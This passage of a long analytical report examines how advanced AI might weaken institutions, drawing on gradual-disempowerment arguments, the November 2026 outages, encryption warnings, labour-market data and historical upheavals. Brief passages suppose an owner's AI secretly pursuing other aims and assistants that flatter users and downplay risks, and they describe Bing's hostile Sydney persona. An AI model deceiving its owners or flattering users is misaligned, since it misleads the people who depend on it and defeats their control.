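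If AI income works like oil income, old democracies should be fairly safe, because they had elections and courts long before they had AI. The danger would be greatest in countries with weak institutions. Drago and Laine are more pessimistic, because few states are as well run as Norway was when it found oil, and no country can build such institutions quickly.

Norway's history shows that good institutions can survive a large oil income that owes little to most citizens' work. But the Norwegian state still depends on its citizens, because most of its revenue comes from sources other than oil and its hospitals, army and police all need people. Its history therefore doesn't show whether good institutions would survive if citizens' work lost its value.

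The comparison with oil fails in two other ways. First, oil runs out or loses its market, so Saudi Arabia has a reason to develop other industries that employ people. AI keeps improving, so a state living off it would lack that reason. Second, governments usually own the oil under their territory, but private companies own most AI. A state would have to tax those companies to live off AI, and one as weak as the state in Hammond's timeline might fail to collect the tax. The companies would then keep the income while the state decayed.

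### How each loss could speed up the others

Kulveit and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the ways institutions depend on people for more than money. Soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their relatives. Officials can apply a harsh rule gently, and judges can interpret it narrowly. But governments may replace all of them with AI to cut costs, reduce corruption or guard against a rival country's army. These checks on government could therefore disappear without any person or AI system trying to seize power.

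Culture, which Kulveit and colleagues take to include beliefs and customs as well as art, depends on people in a similar way. Ideas have always needed human followers, so an idea that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. If AI systems write and pass on much of what people read, a harmful idea could spread whether or not people prosper. A small example is Sydney, the moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in early 2023. News stories about Sydney became training data for later models, and models from other companies could adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting.

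People usually rely on one part of society to correct another, as when a government regulates an industry. Kulveit and colleagues think this protection could fail because influence also flows the other way. For decades, tobacco companies used their profits to sway the law and public opinion. Suppose a haulage company replaces its drivers with AI. It has more money for lobbying, while the drivers' union loses members and fees. Politicians then hear less from drivers and more from the company when they write the next rules on automation. People who get their news and advice from AI may also be harder to organise against the change.

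If a government taxed AI and paid everyone a basic income, people could buy what they needed, but they would depend on a government that no longer depended on them. The government could threaten to stop the payments, and people couldn't respond by threatening to withhold their taxes. This is a serious objection to relying on a basic income alone. The objection is weaker if people are given shares that they own outright, although a government that didn't need its citizens might change property law too.

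Kulveit and colleagues suggest measurements that would help test their account, including AI's share of GDP and the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI makes. *Why do we need social singularity?* points out that such scenarios assume uninterrupted AI progress. An investment bust could slow that progress for several years, and voters might use the time to write new rules.

### Would owners keep their influence?

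*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes in reply, accepts that people may stop earning wages but argues that humanity as a whole would not lose control, because people own the capital. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to human owners, who can have AI invest it for them. If AI systems do earn wages, competition from endless copies may keep those wages low, and governments can tax them. Human owners would also be the main customers for films, news and advice, so they could keep shaping culture through what they buy.

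The notes make a similar point about politics. A few dozen people control the leading AI companies and the governments of the US and China. Truthful AI advisers would warn them if they were about to lose their power through competition, and they are few enough to strike a deal. The author guesses that all humans losing power while AI does what its users intend is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with goals of its own.

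This is little comfort to most people. Suppose a country's income is 100, with 60 going to wages and 40 to capital, and the richest tenth receive 80% of the capital income and 30% of the wages, so that they get 50 and everyone else gets 50. If AI doubles national income and wages disappear, the richest tenth get 160 and everyone else gets 40. The other nine-tenths are only a fifth poorer on average, but their share of income has fallen from a half to a fifth, and those who own no capital have no income. If national income tripled instead, the nine-tenths would get 60, more than before, but their share would still be a fifth.

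The reply in the notes accepts that power would probably become much more concentrated and that most people could therefore be disempowered, but it disputes that the owners would also lose control.

The reply also depends on AI systems serving their owners faithfully, as acknowledged in the notes. If an owner's AI secretly pursued other aims, the owner might still legally hold a fortune but not control how it was used. The reply also assumes that courts and police will continue to protect property. A shareholding is a legal claim, and once the police are automated, whoever controls them can decide whether to enforce it.

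The notes also argue that gradual change gives people time to see the problem and respond, with AI to help them. That is a good reason not to treat the outcome as fixed, but people would need bargaining power to respond, and they would be losing it. In one scenario in the notes, people could respond but don't. About twenty AI developers and hundreds of firms compete for customers, who prefer assistants that flatter them and play down the risks. People who insist on honest advice use AI less, and so own less of the economy each year.

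### What concentrated wealth could do to democracy

*The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes what it calls a tail risk, meaning an unlikely but disastrous outcome. In this scenario, governments desperate for growth and worried about rivals exempt AI companies from ordinary rules. The companies use this advantage to buy up other industries, such as energy and logistics. Because AI matters for defence, governments then bring the companies into the security state through public-private partnerships. A company that supplied much of the world's mental labour could punish a country by cutting off its service, which would have the effect of a national strike.

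In the next stage, the wealthy no longer need educated workers or large armies of citizens. They lose their reason to support public schools or a basic income, and may withdraw into isolated households supplied by machines. Carvalho expects democratic institutions to break then, because they rely on empathy, a shared national identity and each class needing the others. This could happen without a monopoly, since even if many companies sold cheap AI, their owners might have little use for other people's work.

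Carvalho probably overstates how united the elite would be. A company that cut off a country would lose its customers there to rivals. As long as elections still decided who governed, politicians would have a reason to side with the public against unpopular billionaires. The scenario is more plausible if the companies partner with the security state first, since political leaders would then share in the companies' power.

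In Carvalho's account, AI could also make people less capable. As people stop investing in skills they expect AI to take over, anyone who still wants to learn those skills will have fewer experts to learn from. The law professors Woodrow Hartzog and Jessica Silbey similarly argue in *How AI Destroys Institutions* that AI weakens the expertise, deliberation and trust on which public institutions depend. This could begin before anyone loses a job to AI. A judge who signs AI-drafted rulings for ten years may lose the ability to spot a bad one, and a planning committee that accepts an AI summary may never hear an objection that would have changed its decision.

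Software can also help people deliberate. Bullock and colleagues cite Community Notes, which lets users of the social network X attach corrections to misleading posts. Its algorithm favours notes that win support from people on different political sides, and anyone can inspect the code. The damage that Hartzog and Silbey fear therefore depends partly on how the software is designed, although an institution short of money may choose whichever tool saves the most staff time.

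### A failed state or an indifferent one

Both outcomes would leave many people badly governed, but daily life would look very different.

| | If the state fails | If most people are disempowered |
|---|---|---|
| Courts | Cases wait for years and nobody enforces the rulings | Rulings come quickly, under laws that few people understand or can change |
| Taxes | Companies and wealthy people avoid paying | AI companies pay, and the government needs little from anyone else |
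| Elections | The winners can't carry out their promises | Voting continues but has little effect on decisions |
| Police | Private guards protect those who can afford them | Crime is low, and protests achieve nothing |

Only Hammond's essays and *The Order of AI Risks Matters* clearly predict the outcome in the first column. Even in Hammond's timeline, contracts and payments still work inside the private cities, so the collapse mainly affects people who can't get in. Drago and Laine, as well as Kulveit and colleagues, mostly predict the outcome in the second column, as do the notes that reply to them. Carvalho's scenario combines the two, with a powerful elite and a collapse in what everyone else can produce. Bullock and colleagues think a country could end up with either outcome.

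Measures against one danger can make the other worse. Constant surveillance might stop a terrorist with an AI-designed weapon, but it would also free the government from needing people's cooperation. Giving everyone powerful AI would spread influence more widely, including to terrorists. Drago and Laine therefore want governments and companies to build defences against AI-enabled attacks before spreading the most powerful systems. Otherwise, they expect a large AI-enabled attack would lead frightened governments to take central control of the technology and keep it after the emergency ended.

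## Could failures in shared computer systems bring down banks and public services?

Computer failures can stop even a well-capitalised bank from making payments and a well-funded tax office from collecting tax. Most computer faults disrupt one organisation for a few hours. A fault becomes systemic when many organisations depend on the same supplier, when their automated systems respond to an event in the same way, or when other services need the one that has stopped.

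### How faults spread

In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, hospitals postponed operations and some bank customers couldn't log in. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the machines one at a time.

Sharing a supplier can cause banks to have outages at the same time, even if each bank has no more outages than before. Suppose each of five banks has an outage on one day in a thousand. If their systems are separate and the faults unrelated, all five will be down on the same day about once in a million billion days. If all five rely on one supplier that fails just as often, they will all be down together about once every three years, and customers won't be able to use an account at another of the five as a backup.

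AI could add to this kind of dependence. Sienicki and Sienicki point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) that failures may become correlated if essential institutions use the same models. If most banks used one model to detect fraud and it began blocking genuine wage payments, the payments would fail at all those banks at once. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) treats reliance on AI suppliers as a financial-stability issue, alongside the use of AI in banks' core decisions, in trading and by attackers.

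Programs that different companies built separately can also behave alike. In the flash crash of May 2010, one fund's program sold a huge number of share-index futures regardless of price. High-speed trading programs bought and resold them within seconds, often to one another, and other traders withdrew. Share prices fell, then rebounded almost as quickly.

Some funds have to sell shares when the market falls. A fund that promises twice the daily return on a share index holds $200 of shares for every $100 its investors put in. If the index falls 10%, the shares are worth $180 and the investors' stake is $80. The fund now needs only $160 of shares, so it sells $20 worth while prices are falling, and every fund like it does the same. The IMF warned in April 2026 that these funds have grown much larger and could make share prices more volatile.

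None of this requires AI, but AI agents might make it worse if many were trained similarly and reacted to the same news by selling. The Bank of England told members of parliament in April 2026 that it was studying such "herding" with regulators abroad, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). Simulations can show when AI traders would follow one another, but not how much money firms will let these traders control.

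In Microsoft's outage of November 2026, one service disabled another. EconoTimes' *Separate U.S. Technology Failures Disrupt Flights, Email and Banking* (2026) reports that Teams, a workplace chat and meetings service, switched its traffic to a gateway that also handled email. A separate problem had already put nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity out of use, and its software had contained an unnoticed defect since July. At the worst point, more than 80% of the gateway's servers weren't responding.

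An overload like this can spread from server to server. Suppose 100 servers can each handle one unit of work and have 75 units to do between them. If 14 servers fail, the other 86 can still cope. If another service then sends 15 more units, the 86 servers have 90 units to handle. A few fail, their work moves to the rest, and more fail. Most of the system can go down this way, even though a quarter of its capacity was unused at the start.

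### The outages of November 2026

Microsoft's was the first of several large outages within a week.

| Organisation | What failed | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365, 12–13 November | A gateway for email traffic | Mailboxes out of reach and messages late, for almost 24 hours |
| Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), 13 November | The network that connects US air traffic control | No take-offs nationwide for more than four hours, the longest such stop in 25 years |
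| JPMorgan Chase, 16 November | Hardware with a software bug | Late payments, with normal service later that day |
| National Security Agency (NSA), 17 November | An internal network for classified information | Staff lost some internal systems, but the most critical ones kept working |

More than 450 million people couldn't send or receive email, according to McMillan (2026) in *What's Behind the String of Tech Outages Disrupting Business and Travel*. The fault at the FAA destabilised 17 of its 22 regional control centres, and airlines cancelled about 12,500 flights that day, though not all because of the stop. Trouble at JPMorgan Chase also affected customers of other banks. U.S. Bank's systems were working, but it warned that payments involving another bank might be late.

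Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* that US officials found no sign that the outages had a common cause or that hackers were responsible, and that the companies found no evidence of a cyberattack. Microsoft also ruled out AI as the cause of its failure. The FAA's early findings pointed to equipment at two sites, including one where a contractor was installing a new router.

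AI may be indirectly linked to outages, through hurried repairs. In October 2026, AI helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites run on, and organisations rushed to install updates. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, said that some systems had not restarted properly afterwards, including at the NSA. The agency cited scheduled routine maintenance. Both accounts could be true, since installing updates is maintenance, but the case for a link rests on one official's remark about one outage.

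AI could still plausibly cause more outages by finding more software flaws, because the updates that fix them sometimes fail. If one security update in 500 causes an outage, a company that installs 120 updates a year has about a 21% chance of at least one such outage that year. If AI finds five times as many flaws and the company installs 600 updates, the chance rises to about 70%, even if nobody attacks it. Testing each update for longer would lower this risk, but it would also give attackers more time to study the published fix and exploit the flaw, and AI helps them find the flaw faster. The extra outages might be temporary if AI eventually clears the backlog of old flaws.

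### Weaknesses in encryption

Organisations with no supplier in common still use the same few encryption methods. Encryption protects bank logins, private messages and city power grids, as Paoletto (2026) explains in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*. Computers also use related methods to check who sent a payment instruction or a software update.

On 2 December 2026 the NSA and two other US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some encryption now in use. The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat and didn't name the methods. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), called the discovery new and valid but did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).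 He also said the public shouldn't worry about their bank accounts.

The agencies want organisations to move faster to post-quantum encryption, newer methods that should withstand both quantum and ordinary computers. The NSA told operators of classified and military networks to speed up immediately. NIST (2026), which sets US civilian encryption standards, gave similar advice to all organisations, with the most critical systems first, and said it remained confident in the new methods. Anthropic had published research on the mathematics behind those methods two days before the NSA's warning. The NCSC saw no reason in that research to change migration plans (Woollacott, 2026, *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*).

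In the United States, the most important systems must use post-quantum methods to exchange encryption keys by 2030 and to sign data by 2031, and federal agencies must complete the switch by 2035 (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). Britain kept its 2030 deadline for the highest-priority systems, and Whitehouse stressed that it was not optional. Post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of British internet traffic, and most people will get it through automatic updates.

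Deadlines for switching to new encryption may come too late to prevent some harm. The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data in the hope of reading it later, and a ministry that switches in 2030 can't protect data copied in 2026. Exposure of that data would be a serious loss of secrecy, but it wouldn't stop wages or payments.

A botched switch to new encryption could bring down banks and public services. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, fears that panic will lead to a rushed upgrade that takes important systems down, and cites the FAA outage as a warning about network changes. A bank that spends two years on the change can test it at a few branches and reverse it if payments fail, while a bank that allows two weeks may have to switch everything at once. The NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026) recommends making encryption easier to replace, which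 would also help if AI found another weakness later. Experts cited in Geller's *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. For the next few years, a rushed upgrade therefore looks like a bigger threat to everyday services than the weakness it is meant to fix.

### Deliberate attacks

The outages of November 2026 were accidents, and nobody was trying to stop the repairs, so they are a poor guide to what attackers could do. Attackers may delete backups, return after the first recovery, or choose the day when an outage would do the most harm.

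Financial regulators became more worried about this during 2026. In May the Bank of England and other British authorities said that leading AI models might already outperform skilled cyber practitioners in some areas, according to dig.watch's *UK financial regulators highlight operational risks linked to frontier AI*. In July the Bank said that AI had significantly increased the risk to financial stability from cyberattacks and operational failures, as AJ Bell's *Rapid AI advances raising financial stability risks* reported. UK Finance (2026), the British banks' trade association, concluded that firms could have less time to fix flaws.

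Andrew Bailey is governor of the Bank of England and chair of the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from many countries. He warned G20 finance officials in an August letter that AI could make attacks faster, cheaper and easier to repeat on a large scale, according to Slashdot's *Bank of England Chief Warns New AI Models Threaten Global Financial Stability* (2026). The NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) predicts AI-powered attacks on critical British infrastructure within two years, and says years of underspending on technology have left old weaknesses in place. Both warnings are about what attackers will be able to try, and neither establishes how often they will succeed.

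Costa Rica has been through something close to this kind of failure. In April 2022 criminals broke into the computer systems of its finance ministry and other public bodies and demanded a ransom. The new president declared a national emergency in May. The tax and customs systems were offline for about two months. Customs officers went back to paper, importers faced delays, and some public employees were paid the wrong amount. But the government didn't fall, and it eventually restored the systems.

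### What limits the damage

Trading halts give people time to check what automated systems are doing. In the flash crash, a five-second pause on the Chicago futures exchange was enough to stop prices falling. US exchanges now halt all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index drops 7% in a day, halt it again at 13%, and close for the day at 20%. They used the 15-minute halt four times in March 2020, as the pandemic reached the US. A halt can break a loop between trading programs, but it can't stop prices falling if the companies really are worth less.

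Backups work only if they don't share the fault. Two of November's failures involved the backup arrangements themselves. Microsoft's email gateway went down after Teams had switched to a fallback. Workday, whose software many employers use for payroll, had a problem in its disaster-recovery system that left its live data inconsistent. Workday took some customers' systems offline while it investigated.

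Manual methods are slower but don't depend on the same software. Airline staff wrote boarding passes by hand during the CrowdStrike outage. A customs office that normally clears 1,000 shipments a day might clear only 200 on paper. It could process food and medicine first, but after two months 48,000 other shipments would be waiting. An office that had replaced its clerks with AI might have nobody left who knew how to do the work by hand.

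Central banks can lend to a sound bank that has temporarily lost access to its money. In November 1985, because of a software fault, the Bank of New York kept paying for government bonds as they arrived but couldn't deliver them to the buyers and collect the money. The Federal Reserve lent it more than $20 billion overnight, and the crisis passed. The IMF's April 2026 advice to have such lending facilities ready was about market turmoil in general, but it applies here. A central bank would find it much harder to help if an attack had corrupted the bank's records, since nobody could be sure what the bank owned or owed.

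Defenders can also use AI to search their own software for flaws before attackers find them. The British authorities' statement in May called on financial firms to adopt automated AI defences, according to regalert.today's *The Bank, FCA and HM Treasury joint statement on Frontier AI models* (2026). Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, thinks AI is still better at exploiting flaws than at fixing them. Having every bank buy the same AI security product would also be risky, since the product that crashed 8.5 million computers in 2024 was itself a security tool.

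### Short outages or lasting collapse?

The evidence so far suggests that outages will be short but probably more frequent. JPMorgan Chase's payments were back to normal the same day, US flights resumed that evening, and Microsoft's email returned within 24 hours. Even the much longer failure in Costa Rica did not lead to systemic collapse.

How long a failure lasts matters more than how many people it affects on the first day. A shop with enough cash for ten days of bills can survive a day without card payments, but not a month. To stop payments across a whole country for a month, attackers would probably have to destroy both the live records and the backups at several major banks, or keep breaking systems faster than staff could restore them. Sienicki and Sienicki argue more generally that evidence for one step towards catastrophe doesn't by itself support the later steps. AI has made it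 easier to find flaws, but the outages and attacks described here don't show that attackers can prevent recovery on that scale.

That record is only partly reassuring, because most of it comes from accidents or from attackers without today's AI. A moderate failure could also become dangerous if it happened at a bad time. If several banks went offline while lenders were already losing money in an AI investment bust, savers who couldn't see their balances might fear their money was gone and rush to withdraw it once the systems came back.

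## What do jobs, markets and public bodies show so far?

The US labour market in late 2026 doesn't appear to be collapsing. Unemployment was 4.0% in November, and employers laid off only 1% of workers in October, close to a historic low, as Irwin reports in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (2026). But office employment has fallen since 2023, and several studies suggest that young people are finding it harder to get the kinds of job AI can do. Economists disagree about whether AI is the reason.

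### The missing office jobs

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US, a non-profit that funds retraining, estimated that the US would have about 33.4 million white-collar jobs if employment had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019. It has 31.9 million, a shortfall of 1.5 million, according to Irwin and Brown's *1m+ missing jobs* (2026). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

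The 1.5 million shortfall depends heavily on the assumed trend. If white-collar employment would have grown half a percentage point a year more slowly than assumed after 2019, the shortfall would be only about 0.4 million. The fall of 700,000 is firmer because it doesn't rely on a trend. But it began a few months after ChatGPT came out, when AI could do far less office work than it can now, so AI is unlikely to explain the early part. The researchers mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring spree as other possible causes.

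RAISE US has more than $500 million to spend on training, and its partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation (Boak, 2026, *AI is plowing through the workplace*). It has an interest in people taking the problem seriously, but the report's caution about causes makes it more credible.

Office hiring may be recovering. Professional and business services added about 70,000 jobs in October, more than any trend since 2023 would suggest, and Marketplace's *Latest jobs report shows a white-collar hiring turnaround* (2026) calls the increase a surprise. Job openings in finance and insurance also rose by 162,000. But the hiring rate across the economy stayed at 3.4%, so more openings had not yet led to more hiring.

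### Fewer jobs for beginners

The best-known evidence on young workers comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), which tracks employment up to September 2025 using records from ADP, the largest US payroll software provider. Among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, employment fell by 16% relative to other workers, after accounting for firm-wide shocks. Employment of experienced workers held steady. The losses were concentrated in occupations where AI tends to do the work instead of helping a person do it.

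Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, checked this against public data from 21 states. They compared the fifth of industries most exposed to AI with all the others. The table shows how employment changed between 2021–2022 and the end of 2025.

| | Most exposed industries | Other industries |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 22–24 | −13% | +9% |
| Aged 35–44 | +2% | +7% |

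Exposed industries lost ground among both age groups, by about 20% among young workers and 5% among older ones. This is a fall of about 16% for the young relative to older workers, which matches the figure in the payroll study.

Meng and Chen then repeated the calculation for the recessions of 2001 and 2008–2009 and their aftermath, before generative AI, and found relative falls of between 15% and 18%. Young people in these industries evidently do badly whenever employers cut back. This time, however, the US has not had a recession, and a fall this large is unusual without one. Older workers in the exposed industries also lost jobs in the earlier recessions, whereas their employment now seems to have held up.

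A separate household survey also casts doubt on the result. It showed a relative fall of about 12%, but this shrank to 2%, too small to distinguish from chance, when Meng and Chen gave equal weight to every combination of occupation, state and month. They conclude that young people probably have less access to these jobs, but that their data can't show whether AI is responsible.

Evidence from Europe is mixed. Humlum and Vestergaard, cited by Meng and Chen, found that early-career employment fell no more at Danish workplaces that had adopted AI than at others. In France, employers have hired fewer young people into permanent posts in jobs highly exposed to AI, but they have also ended fewer of those contracts. Swedish researchers point out that laws protecting long-serving staff could make any cutback fall on young workers, even if AI did not cause it.

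### How slow hiring can hide displacement or imitate it

A company can replace people with AI without laying anyone off. About 2.1% of American workers quit in October. If a company lost workers at that rate and didn't replace one in twenty of them, it would shrink by about 1.3% a year. Over three and a half years it would shrink by more than 4%, roughly the size of the white-collar shortfall, without any layoffs appearing in the statistics.

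The people who would have filled those jobs may not appear as unemployed either. A graduate who can't find work as a programmer may take a job in a restaurant, go back to university or stop looking. People who stop looking aren't counted in the labour force, and November's unemployment rate fell partly because 178,000 people left it, as Rainey reports in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (2026). The labour force shrank by a million over the year. If that million were all counted as unemployed, the rate would be about 4.6%.

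That is probably far too pessimistic. People also leave the labour force to retire, and the economist Guy Berger doubts that it is really shrinking. According to his *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)* (2026), 80.7% of people of prime working age had jobs, the same share as a month earlier. Berger expects unemployment to keep falling even though employers are adding few jobs.

The same pattern can arise without AI. Suppose a company employs 100 people aged 22 to 25. Each year it recruits 25 22-year-olds, and 25 other employees turn 26. If it cuts recruitment to 15 a year, it will have 80 young employees after two years. Its older group still gains 25 people a year from the younger one, so it needn't shrink. A researcher would see a 20% relative fall among young employees whether the company was using AI, paying more to borrow or correcting for too much hiring in 2021. *Generative AI and the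 Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) describes research that raises this objection to some estimates of entry-level job losses.

Interest rates are a serious rival explanation because US rates began to rise steeply in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out. Companies that depend on borrowed money or investors' optimism, as many technology firms do, postponed projects and stopped recruiting. Rates are still high, and CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) links the latest slowdown to high rates and inflation.

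Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't separates these causes better, since both face the same interest rates. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger did this for the US and found that junior employment fell relative to senior employment at firms that adopted AI, mainly because they hired fewer juniors. The Danish study made a similar comparison and found no such effect. These comparisons could still mislead, because the firms that adopted AI first may also be the ones that over-hired most.

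### The case that AI has not raised unemployment

In July 2026, Anthropic's Peter McCrory saw no significant effect of AI on the US labour market, according to *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (Lichtenberg, 2026). He cited an unemployment rate of 4.2% and roughly one job opening for every unemployed person. He also cited evidence that unemployment had not risen more among workers whose tasks people often automate with Claude, Anthropic's AI, than among others. McCrory didn't expect AI to make unemployment noticeably higher within a year.

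McCrory explains this by saying that AI's abilities are "jagged", meaning very good at some tasks and poor at others that look no harder. Every occupation on the US Labor Department's list included tasks that Claude did not handle, so someone still had to do those and catch mistakes. Anthropic has a commercial reason to reassure people, but McCrory was contradicting the company's chief executive. A bigger problem is that unemployment figures for an occupation largely miss people who have never had a job in it, and a hiring freeze affects them most.

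Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found that unemployment among recent graduates did not jump in the summer of 2026 compared with earlier summers. Nor did it rise significantly relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but weren't counted as unemployed made the rate nearly two percentage points higher, but this broader rate did not rise significantly in 2026 either. This is strong evidence against mass unemployment among graduates. It is compatible with the payroll study, since graduates who can't enter one occupation may be finding work in another, perhaps on lower pay.

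In a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers in the summer of 2026, only about 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, while about 9% credited AI with a promotion or similar advance, according to SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026). If the sample is representative, 3% would be nearly five million people. By comparison, employers lay off about 1.6 million people every month, even at today's low rate. Workers may misjudge why they lost a job, and the survey can't count jobs that employers never advertised.

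Employers' own explanations for staff cuts are unreliable too. Landymore (2026), in *Credit Rating Firm Says the Economy Is About to Be Obliterated*, reports that many economists suspect companies of blaming AI for cuts they would have made anyway to save money. Landymore also reports that the small rating agency Egan-Jones considers a complete disruption of the economy "all but certain".

The BIS comparison of American industries found that productivity grew faster and employment grew more slowly in the sectors more exposed to AI. This would be consistent with displacement, but those sectors may also have over-hired earlier. In June, the BIS concluded that large-scale displacement had not yet happened, although more companies were telling investors that they intended to automate.

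### Citrini's milestones for autumn 2026

Citrini's scenario of a crash caused by layoffs placed several events in October and the months around it. It didn't give an unemployment rate for October, but its figures for job openings and unemployed people per opening imply about 9.4 million unemployed, or 5.5% of today's labour force.

| Milestone | In the scenario | Official figures |
|---|---|---|
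| Job openings in October | Below 5.5 million, down 15% in a year | 7.7 million |
| Unemployed people per opening | About 1.7 | About 0.9 |
| Unemployment | About 5.5% (implied) | 4.1% in October, 4.0% in November |
| Openings in office work | Falling sharply | Up in October in finance and in professional services |
| Wages after inflation | Falling for most of 2026 | Hourly pay up 3.0% in a year, prices up 3.7% |

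The openings figure comes from ABC News' *US job openings rose to 7.7 million in October* (2026), and the ratio uses the 6.9 million unemployed in Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report (Payrolls and Unemployment)* (2026). As a share of all jobs, openings were the highest since May 2024. Citrini's labour-market timetable has therefore failed its first test by a wide margin.

Only the fall in real wages matches Citrini's scenario, and it is weak support because the main cause is different. Pay has grown by 3%, but prices have risen faster, mainly because war in the Middle East has pushed up energy prices. In the scenario, workers are worse off because displaced professionals compete for lower-paid jobs.

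Share prices are a poor test of Citrini Research's scenario, because a booming stock market would fit it and an ordinary AI boom equally well. In the scenario, the S&P 500 is near 8,000, the Nasdaq is above 30,000 and profits are at a record in October 2026, just before the trouble begins.

Software companies' results could provide more evidence. In the scenario, ServiceNow, which sells workplace software, reports in October that growth in new contracts has slowed from 23% to 14%, and it cuts 15% of its staff. Such a report from one company would be weak evidence, because a bad quarter can have many causes. The scenario depends on customers across the industry cancelling licences, and they have little reason to do so on that scale while layoffs are near a historic low. Even without layoffs, software companies could lose money if customers used AI to bargain for lower prices.

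None of this refutes the mechanism, because its first step, large layoffs, hasn't happened. The job market was also weak in November, when employers cut 6,000 jobs although analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000, and the government revised its job figures for the previous two months down by 78,000.

### Why capable AI has changed the economy so little

One reason is that many companies don't yet use AI. The Census Bureau's figure of about a quarter is an average, and the share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). In Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026), 53% of employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily. The two surveys can both be right, since large firms employ many people and some staff use AI their employer hasn't bought.

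Companies can use AI without profiting from it. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 37% of companies reported any effect from AI on their operating profit, and that this share had not grown.

In software, the other work needed for a release can limit the gains from faster coding. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). Suppose a release takes 100 days, with 36 spent on coding and 64 on design, testing, approval and talking to customers. If AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast, the coding takes 13 days and the whole release takes 77. The company can then make 30% more releases a year. Even if coding took no time, the company could make only 56% more releases unless it also sped up the other work. Downloads did not keep pace either, so some of the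 extra software may have had few users.

The BIS reports that AI often cuts the time for a single task by 20% to 50%, while most estimates of its effect on total productivity growth are below 1% a year. The saving across the economy is smaller when AI helps with only some tasks and only some firms use it. For example, if AI saves 30% of the time on a fifth of tasks, and a quarter of firms use it, the total saving is 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.25, or 1.5%. If every firm used it, the saving would be 6%. If it also saved that much time on three-fifths of tasks, the saving would be 18%.

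Slow effects so far are weak evidence that later effects will be slow. The effect of AI depends on how widely it is used multiplied by the range of tasks it can do, so the effect grows faster when both increase. AI that could test and approve software as well as write it would also remove several delays at once. Companies would still have to reorganise and find customers, which could take years.

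### What would move first

Each route to collapse should affect some statistics before others. The table gives an early indicator for each and its latest level.

| Route | What would probably move first | Latest level |
|---|---|---|
| Layoffs reduce demand | Hiring, then layoffs | 3.4% and 1% of jobs a month |
| AI investment fails | Profits at companies that buy AI | 37% report any effect |
| Governments lose revenue | Pay after inflation | Hourly pay down about 0.7% in a year |
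| People lose bargaining power | Resignations and the share of adults in work | 2.1% of workers a month; 59.3% of adults |
| Shared computer systems fail | The length of major outages | Up to about 24 hours in November 2026 |

Layoffs would be the clearest warning sign for the demand route. Low hiring alone can continue for years while most people keep their incomes, as it has since 2023. If the monthly layoff rate rose from 1% to 1.5%, about 800,000 more people would lose their jobs each month, and household spending would soon fall unless hiring rose too. A rise confined to firms that had adopted AI would point to displacement rather than an ordinary recession, which would be more likely to raise layoffs across construction, shops and offices.

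The profit figure is a crude guide to an investment bust because it doesn't show how large the effects are. Lenders would learn more from spending by customers outside the AI industry. Public revenue depends as much on how many people are in work as on hourly pay. A year of falling real wages caused by expensive oil is not evidence that AI is shrinking the tax base.

Resignations are a sign of workers' bargaining power because people rarely quit unless they expect to find another job. The resignation rate fell slightly in October, despite the rise in openings. Signs that a state was losing the ability to govern, such as longer waits for court hearings and more unpaid tax, would be harder to spot in time. For example, the US tax authority publishes its estimates of unpaid tax years after the money was due.

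## What happened to institutions, and who gained, in earlier upheavals?

The data on AI's effects cover only a few years and don't include a crisis, so evidence about how institutions behave in an upheaval has to come from history. Britain's industrialisation, Germany's great inflation, the Depression of the 1930s and Russia in the 1990s all moved large amounts of income or property from some people to others, at very different speeds.

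### Britain's industrialisation

From the 1770s, British manufacturers replaced hand tools with machines, first for spinning and later for weaving. In *Engels' pause*, Allen (2009) estimates that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. The title refers to Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in 1845, as this period of slow wage growth was ending. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%.

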